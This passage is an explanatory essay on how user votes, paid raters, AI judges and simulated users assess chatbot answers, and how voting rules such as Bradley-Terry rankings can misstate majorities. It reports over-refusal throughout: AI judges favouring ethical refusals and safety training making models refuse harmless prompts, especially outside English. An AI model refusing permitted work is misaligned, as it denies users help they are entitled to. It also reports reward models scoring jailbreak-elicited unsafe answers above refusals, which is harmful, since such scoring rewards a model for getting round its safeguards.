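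Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied which values people prefer in a chatbot's answers. A grieving person, for instance, might want a chatbot to draw on their faith or to leave religion out. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the study, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned in opposite directions, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. The third was balanced, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama.

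The 21 models tested varied less than the people within each country did. When the models answered in English, they nearly always leaned towards secular reasoning and individual freedom, and their range of answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may be too low because it leaves out every case in which someone chose the standard Llama answer.

People can't choose an answer that no model gives, which limits what any vote can show. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Similarly, if guardrails make both models in a comparison refuse, the voter can reject both but can't show how much better a full answer would have been.

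Familiarity with AI seems to have only a limited effect on what people say they want. Kirk and colleagues found that 32.3% of the 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years used language models daily, up from 5.3%. Only 2.1% had never used one, down from 19.4%. Yet 92% agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still described what they wanted. This figure may overstate how stable preferences are, because people tend to stand by their own words and those who had come to dislike AI may not have returned to the study.

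### Judging someone else's question

OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, following the company's instructions. These raters had to guess what the customer needed. For example, if a prompt asks how to open a front-door lock without a key, the rater doesn't know whether the customer is locked out of their own home.

The most direct way to test whether people judge answers to their own prompts differently than outsiders do would be to have both rate the same answers. Anthropic's first 2022 study provides some indirect evidence. Its raters wrote their own prompts, and researchers agreed with their choices 63% of the time. OpenAI's raters, nearly all of whom judged prompts they hadn't written, agreed with one another 73% of the time. Writers may know things about their own requests that outsiders don't. But OpenAI had also screened its raters for agreement,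 which could explain the whole gap.

Perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard, because people's own answers aren't fully consistent. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the same four models after each round, and their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time.

Showdown comes closer to real use than most rating tasks. While a user is chatting with a model, the app occasionally offers a second answer from another model, with both names hidden. The user can decline before seeing either answer. After a vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer, so a careless choice makes the user's own chat worse.

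Some of the habits that people blame on hurried raters also appear among users who ask their own questions and have a stake in the answers. These users favoured long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they associate the wait with more careful thought.

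Paid annotators don't always prefer flattery. Zhang and colleagues collected a separate dataset, Community Alignment, from 3,603 people who earned $28 to $90 an hour and went through training and attention checks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 9,432 of its English comparisons. The annotators chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of these comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable.

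That is close to an even split, whereas the participants in *PRISM-X* gave somewhat higher ratings to more sycophantic models. Training may have made the annotators more careful. But Meta had also designed the answers to express different values, so the annotators may have cared less about whether an answer agreed with them than about whether it fit their outlook. The contrast gives some reason to doubt that every set of human ratings teaches a model to flatter.

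### AI models as judges

AI judges cost far less than people, and developers use them to test and train models. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, his second paper on refusals, Pasch (2025) gave two AI models the same 49,938 Arena comparisons that users had voted on. Each judge saw the prompt and both answers, then picked the better one or called a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won, lost and tied.

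| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did. They lost about equally often with both judges, so part of the difference comes from GPT-4o calling fewer ties. Users' ties very likely include "both are bad" votes, an option GPT-4o didn't have.

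GPT-4o called fewer ties than users did. A rough calculation suggests that this can explain why it rated technical refusals more favorably than users did, but it can't fully explain the same difference for ethical refusals. Users called ties in 41% of the comparisons that involved an ethical refusal, and GPT-4o in 19%. If GPT-4o had agreed with users on everything else and split the extra 22 percentage points evenly between wins and losses, ethical refusals would have won 19% of its comparisons, but they won 31%. For technical refusals, the same calculation predicts 28.5%, and they won 27%.

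The gap also remained when Pasch applied most of the controls from the first paper. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. (The first paper's figure for users was 37.5, because the controls were not quite the same.)

Pasch suspects that the judges favour ethical refusals because their safety training taught them to give such answers. This is plausible, but both judges had safety training, and testing the idea would require one without it. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains an assistant on such judgments will make it refuse more readily than users would like. If that assistant then judges the next one, the bias could persist unintentionally.

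Reward models can err in either direction. Zheng and colleagues found that six of them undervalued partial compliance and often ranked it lowest, although participants liked it best of the four kinds of refusal. The reward model trained on Arena's votes erred the other way, scoring unsafe answers above refusals. But an honest judge would have had a reason to give partial compliance a low score, because the version in the experiment was deliberately vague and hid what it left out.

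### Simulated users

Some researchers have an AI model play the user as well as the judge. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o the profile of each participant in *PRISM-X*, including their age, values and written instructions. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

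One version of the simulated users reproduced the overall order of the models exactly, and the other swapped only the top two. But both were much worse at predicting individuals. They named a person's favourite in 40.1% of trials when they read the real conversations and 32.3% when they held their own. Random guessing would score 25%, and the person's own consistency was 68.8%, so the simulated users got about a third and a sixth of the way from the first figure to the second.

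Both results can be true because individual errors cancel out over 1,855 trials, so a simulation that is only slightly better than chance can get an average right while being wrong about most people. Ranking only four models was also a fairly easy test.

The simulated users also had biases. When they held the conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. Human participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

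A bigger problem for studying guardrails is that simulated users favoured safe policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only humans raised abortion, immigration to Britain and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Simulated users also flattered the assistant far more than people did. Users who avoid sensitive subjects will seldom meet a refusal, so a test that relies on simulated users could miss the behaviour that annoys real users most.

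### What safety training costs in other languages

Most of the evidence about refusals comes from people writing in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether the same safety training has greater drawbacks for speakers of other languages.

They compared four open models with altered versions that no longer had their safety training. The prompts were harmless but looked suspicious, like the question about how to "kill" a Linux process. The researchers used 300 in English and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which version's answer was more helpful. The researchers define the cost of safety in each language as

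cost = win rate of the version without safety training

The score gives partial credit for close calls, and 50% means that the judge found the two versions equally helpful overall.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
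| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost", but this is true of only two of the four models. Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference on average, and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The researchers attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English. Their own safety test gives little support for this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to about 7% of harmful requests both in English and, on average, in the other languages.

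"Cost" is also a misleading word for some of these figures, because a score below 50% means that the judge preferred the version with safety training. On average, it did so for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 in every language. Removing the training may have damaged the models in other ways. In the study, the safety-trained versions of these two models had a much smaller advantage outside English.

Two checks suggest that the difference is real. On ordinary requests, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so it arises mainly when a prompt looks risky. Among answers of similar length, it remained but was smaller, at 13.3 and 8.0 points. Outright refusals explained much of the difference on the hardest prompts. On the others, the safety-trained versions more often gave answers with less practical detail, which counting refusals would not reveal.

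No ordinary users took part. Three native speakers, of English, Korean and Chinese, each checked about 100 of GPT-5-mini's judgments. When both the speaker and GPT-5-mini picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. Translated English prompts may also differ from what a Thai speaker would ask. Still, a company that tested Gemma-3 only on English speakers could easily conclude that its safety training had very little downside for users, and miss the different result in Thai.

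### When the harm falls on someone else

All these differences are reasons to trust users over raters and AI judges when the user is the only person affected. For example, if an assistant refuses to explain how to stop a Linux process, the user loses something and nobody gains, so the user's complaint is enough to show that the refusal was wrong.

The front-door lock example is different because a burglar who gets good instructions will rate them highly, and the victim doesn't get to rate them. Pasch declines to say whether users or AI judges are right about refusals for a similar reason. Users may find a refusal irritating even when it serves a legitimate purpose, such as protecting children. Raters can be instructed to consider people whom a response could harm, which is why OpenAI told its raters in 2022 to give harmlessness more weight than helpfulness in most tasks.

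Simple arithmetic shows what each group can contribute. Explaining the lock does more good than harm if

share of honest askers × benefit to each > share of burglars × harm done by each

If one in 100 people who ask is a burglar, the explanation is worth giving unless the harm each burglar does with it is more than 99 times the benefit to each honest person. Users' ratings are good evidence of the benefit, but almost no evidence of how many askers are burglars or how much damage each burglar does. Raters don't know these things either, but whoever writes their instructions can find out from police records or locksmiths.

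The weakness of this argument is that the instructions come from the company, so a rater who follows them expresses the company's view of what the neighbours would want. The company also has its own interests, such as avoiding bad publicity, and the raters are not harmed themselves if the instructions are too strict. A fairer panel for the lock question would include both people who have recently locked themselves out and people who have recently had a break-in, and they would all judge the same answers.

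## Why a share of votes is not a majority of people

People who say that "most people prefer" one kind of assistant are usually citing a share of votes. The claim can be wrong even if every vote is honest and the voters perfectly represent the public, because some people vote far more than others and a ranking can put one assistant first when a majority prefers another.

### Heavy voters

Suppose 100 people compare answers that comply with a request to answers that refuse it. Twenty of them cast 60% of the votes and pick the complying answer 80% of the time. The other 80 cast the remaining 40% of the votes and pick it 40% of the time. The complying answer's share of the votes is

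0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

but only 20 of the 100 people usually favour it. If each person counted equally, its share would be 48%.

Voting on real sites is uneven too. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found that only 115 of the 13,383 people in one set of Arena votes had taken part in at least 25 comparisons. Those 115 wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and one wrote 380. On a similar site for AI-generated 3D objects, the median user cast 8 votes and the average was 15.2. *3D Arena* (2025) takes these figures as a sign of broad participation rather than dominance by "super voters", but they are consistent with both, because the 3.7% of users who voted more than 50 times could have cast anywhere from 12% to about two-thirds of all votes.

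LMArena tells visitors they can submit as many prompts and votes as they like. When Arena (2025) described the topics in its data, it counted only one vote per conversation so that long conversations wouldn't dominate. But someone who starts 50 conversations still counts 50 times.

Some votes express no real preference. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found more than 1,000 prompts in LMArena's data that were just greetings, such as "hi there". The two answers often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time. Analysts can't easily remove such votes because, as *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out, a careless vote often looks like an arbitrary choice between two answers that are hard to tell apart.

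Random votes distort a result less than people who vote many times. They pull a two-way result towards an even split, so on their own they usually shrink a majority rather than create one. If 70% of attentive voters prefer an answer and a fifth of all votes are random, the answer gets 66% of the votes.

### How a majority's favourite can come second

Now suppose everyone votes equally often and there are three assistants: strict (S), moderate (M) and unfiltered (U). Of 100 people, 55 rank them U, M, S and the other 45 rank them M, S, U.

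U beats both M and S by 55 to 45. That makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head to head. But M beats S by 100 to 0, so M has the highest average win rate, at 72.5%, compared with 55% for U and 22.5% for S.

A Bradley-Terry ranking based on equal numbers of votes for each pair therefore puts M first. The table compares the real votes with the votes the best-fitting scores predict.

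| Pair | Real result | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| U against M | U wins 55% | U wins 37% |
| U against S | U wins 55% | U wins 73% |
| M against S | M wins 100% | M wins 82% |

The scores put M ahead of U, even though U beat M. No set of scores could fit all three results, because M's huge win over S implies that M is much stronger than S, while U's modest wins over both imply that M and S are equally strong.

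Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough votes and equally sampled pairs, Bradley-Terry scores always rank options by their average win rate, not only in this example. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, produces the same order. Reward models also use the Bradley-Terry formula, so preference training on these votes would push an assistant towards M too.

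*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions an exception. If only one person judges each pair of answers, preference training does follow pairwise majorities and finds the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every rival. That answer wins all of its comparisons, so it also has the highest average. But the "majority" on each pair is one person, so this is little evidence of what a population wants.

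If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count at least gives the preferred answer a higher score, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. Real reward models can fail to do even this, because they have to calculate scores from the features of an answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a proof that when the score is a simple weighted sum of features, standard training can rank one answer above another that every voter prefers.

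### How the other options affect the winner

Nobody in the example ranks S first, but including S changes the winner. Without it, U beats M by 55 to 45 and tops the ranking.

Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose U's developer releases a copy that everyone ranks just below the original. U beats its copy 100 to 0, and its average win rate rises to 70%, while M's falls to 63%. U now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about U or M. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this "clone effect" among the known weaknesses of Borda-like methods.

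Voters can exploit the same weakness. If U's 55 supporters voted for S whenever S faced M, M's average would fall to 45% and U would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way. Arena's visitors would find this harder to do because they don't know which models they are comparing.

The result also depends on how often people see each pair. If a site showed U against M more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, and didn't correct for this, U would come first. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise this concern in *Distortion of AI Alignment* because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. The reweighting that Chiang and colleagues described corrects for this imbalance.

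No voting method avoids every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem, which *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies to preference training, covers methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a method ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then one person's ranking decides every outcome. The Borda count avoids this by letting where people rank S affect whether U or M ranks higher.

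*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) stresses that theorems about elections don't carry over perfectly to AI. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas an assistant can write an endless variety of answers, and it changes as its developer collects more votes.

A company that wants one product that few customers hate could reasonably choose M, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank U last. But the company couldn't truthfully say that most people prefer M to U.

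### What identical results can hide

Even a full set of head-to-head results doesn't show how individual people rank the models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that judge six models, a to f. In one, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. Every head-to-head result is the same in both populations, so Bradley-Terry gives both the same ranking, with a, b and c on top.

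In the second population, everyone's favourite is among those three. In the first, 40% of people like those three least and f most. If f were an unfiltered assistant, the votes couldn't show whether it was the favourite of 40% of people or of almost nobody. To find out, a site would have to ask the same people about several pairs.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for whether a ranking shuts out a group like this. The ranking fails if more than 1/k of users prefer some other model to all of its top k models. In the first population, the ranking fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three. In experiments based on LMArena data, standard Bradley-Terry rankings could fail a similar test, while the researchers' own method did much better.

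### When preferences go in circles

Sometimes there is no majority favourite. Suppose a third of people rank the assistants U, M, S, a third M, S, U and a third S, U, M. Someone might hold the last ranking because they dislike vague half-answers more than either a full answer or a clear refusal. Two-thirds of people then prefer U to M, two-thirds prefer M to S, and two-thirds prefer S to U. Whichever assistant a company releases, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

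With three people and three options, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce such a cycle. The chance grows with the number of options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people rank n answers at random, then

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Among enough answers, a cycle is almost certain.

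But cycles are less likely than they would be if people ranked answers at random, because nearly everyone puts a correct answer above gibberish. A cycle among mediocre answers also doesn't matter much if another answer beats them all.

Real votes are slightly inconsistent. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzed the same Arena comparisons that Pasch used to study refusals. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. No set of scores for the models could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the results (measured as log-odds). Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than one in 100 simulations.

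This misfit doesn't require a cycle. The original example with 55 and 45 people has a large misfit, yet U beats every alternative. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a clear winner in early Arena data, where GPT-4 beat each of the other models selected for the test. Cycles therefore don't seem to be a serious problem at the top of such rankings. However, these votes cover all kinds of requests, and people might disagree in more complicated ways about the few that involve guardrails.

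A maximal lottery can handle cycles. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat it on average. In the three-way cycle, each assistant gets a one-in-three chance. In the original example, the lottery always picks U. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* applies a version of this method to about 136,000 LMArena votes on 53 models. The method is sensible for evaluating models, but few users would want an assistant whose guardrails changed at random.

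### How much people care

A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the minority who need the grant, the information might determine whether they can afford college. A chatbot trained on users' votes would leave that information out. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

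Gölz and colleagues calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each option gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and define distortion as

distortion = average benefit of the best option / average benefit of the chosen option

for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. People vote according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably they choose what benefits them more. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

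(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Maximal lotteries achieve this limit. The Borda count, and therefore a Bradley-Terry ranking, has higher distortion, but never more than the square of the limit. With β = 1, the limit is 1.08 and its square is 1.17, so the difference is small. With β = 5, the limit is 2.5 and its square is 6.4.

More reliable voters make the problem worse. People who nearly always pick what benefits them do so whether the benefit is small or large, so their votes reveal less about how much they care.

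Suppose β = 5 and an unfiltered answer gives 20 of 100 people a benefit of 1 and the other 80 nothing. A cautious answer gives those 80 a benefit of 0.1 and the 20 nothing. The vote is almost exactly a tie, because nearly all of the 20 choose the unfiltered answer and so do about 38% of the 80, since the difference matters little to them. But the average benefit is 0.20 for the unfiltered answer and 0.08 for the cautious one.

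These are worst cases, not estimates of what happens in practice. When training also keeps the assistant close to the original model, as it usually does, the worst case for standard preference training grows exponentially with β. Nobody has measured the loss for refusals.

Strong preferences also don't always deserve more weight. A burglar may want instructions for picking a lock more than anyone else does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

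Researchers can ask people how much they care. PRISM used a slider partly to measure this, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than simple choices are. One person's 90 may express the same enthusiasm as another's 70.

### What the votes were about

A majority of votes can also depend on which questions people ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* found that about 30% of LMArena's prompts concerned programming and software. Suppose a complying assistant wins 65% of votes on programming and 45% on everything else. It would win 51% overall if 30% of prompts were about programming, but 47% if only 10% were.

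Ties and missing votes can also make a minority of people look like a majority. If 100 people each see a full answer beside a refusal, 30 might vote for the full answer, 20 might vote for the refusal, 25 might call a tie and 25 might close the page without voting. With ties excluded, the full answer would win 60% of votes, although only 30 of the 100 people chose it.

Leaving out ties can make predictions more accurate, but it can also exaggerate how many people have a preference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings made predictions 1% to 3% more accurate. It also found that ties made up 30% to 40% of comparisons and were more common when questions were very easy or had a clear right answer. Ties seemed to depend more on the question than on whether the models were equally good.

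A near-even split can also mean that voters missed something. Xing's example is a fluent but subtly misleading answer. If one of two legal answers contains an error that only a lawyer would notice, the vote may be close to 50-50 even though that answer is much worse. More votes from the same kind of people won't fix this, but giving voters more time or expert help might.

Assistants also differ in many ways at once, so even a real majority for an unfiltered assistant wouldn't prove that a majority wants fewer refusals. Suppose X and Y differ in tone, accuracy and how often they refuse. Two of five people prefer X on all three features. The other three each prefer X on just one feature, a different one for each person, and Y on the other two. If people choose the assistant they prefer on more features, Y wins by three votes to two. Yet on each feature, including refusals, three of the five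 prefer X.

Training data can also combine ratings made by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 ratings, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored the unsafe answer higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness ratings did so 3.7% of the time. Training on both gave 25.1%, a compromise that no group of raters had chosen. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range. This cut the figure to 13.4% and reduced accuracy on helpfulness only slightly.

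A clean test of guardrails compares two versions of the same model, and direct votes between them are a better guide than their leaderboard scores. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than Bradley-Terry scores predict. The large version of Llama 3 beat the small one in 64.7% of direct votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Versions of the same model also tied more often than unrelated models did, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. Correcting for these effects barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the problem mainly affects close comparisons.

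### People who don't vote

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for a former partner's home address, and it helps them all. Of these, 990 want to return belongings or send legal papers, and ten are stalkers. All 1,000 might vote for the answer, but the stalkers' victims would have no vote.

Giving the victims a vote wouldn't help much, since they would lose by 1,000 to ten. The problem is that each vote counts the same, whether the voter was stalked or was saved a trip to the post office.

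It would be fairer to ask people what they prefer before they know whether they will be the user or the person an answer could harm. Anyone might one day need a former partner's address or be hiding from a former partner. Someone who considers both possibilities has a reason to weigh the convenience against the danger, but a user waiting for an answer doesn't. People who rate or vote on answers are almost never asked to consider both.

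### When a majority should decide

A majority has the best claim to decide when everyone has to live with the same result. If a company can offer only one default setting, it is hard to defend one that most people dislike. But most assistants don't have to behave the same way for everyone. In the example with 55 and 45 people, the company could offer both U and M, and everyone would get their first choice, whichever had the majority.

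Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) argue this mathematically in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If half of users benefit only from one answer and half only from another, any single policy for everyone gives an average benefit of 0.5, while giving each group its preferred answer raises the average to 1. They also tested a method that learns from one comparison per person but can treat groups differently. In a simulation based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix.

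Coffee is an easy case because what one person drinks doesn't hurt anyone else. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and if those groups don't help predict what people want, its worst-case guarantee is no better than before. For guardrails, letting users choose a setting may be better than guessing what they want from their age or politics.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that PRISM's participants often distinguished between what an assistant should do "by default" and what it should do "if requested". Someone might want a chatbot to avoid graphic violence unless they are writing a crime novel. A vote between two answers can't express that preference. They also mention an earlier proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which people adjust an assistant to their liking but can't override certain rules set by the community.

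Personal settings have drawbacks even when only the user is affected. Some people will choose flattery and be worse off for it. Others will never find the settings, so the default still matters. A company also has to keep children out of adult modes, which was one of the obstacles to OpenAI's plan for erotica.

The case for common rules is much stronger when an answer could hurt other people, because a guardrail that anyone can switch off doesn't stop a stalker. But common rules also burden the 990 honest people who need an address, and the people who write the rules may be too cautious because they don't share that burden. Common rules are therefore best suited to requests where the possible harm is severe and a refusal is only a small burden on honest users.

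It is less clear what to do when people dislike what others do with an assistant. Suppose Ann wants nobody to use an unfiltered assistant but, if someone must, would rather use it herself than let Bob. Bob would like to use it, but would prefer that only Ann did, because he thinks it would do her good. If each decides for themselves, Bob uses it and Ann doesn't. Yet both would prefer that Ann used it and Bob didn't. Sen proved that no rule can always let at least two people make such personal decisions and also respect every unanimous preference, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* also applies his theorem to preference training.

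People who think Ann's wishes about Bob's assistant should count will want more questions put to a vote than people who would leave Bob alone unless his assistant harms somebody. The 45 people who rank U last may only disapprove of how the other 55 use it, in which case they can use M and lose little. But if U also helps burglars, using M doesn't protect their homes.
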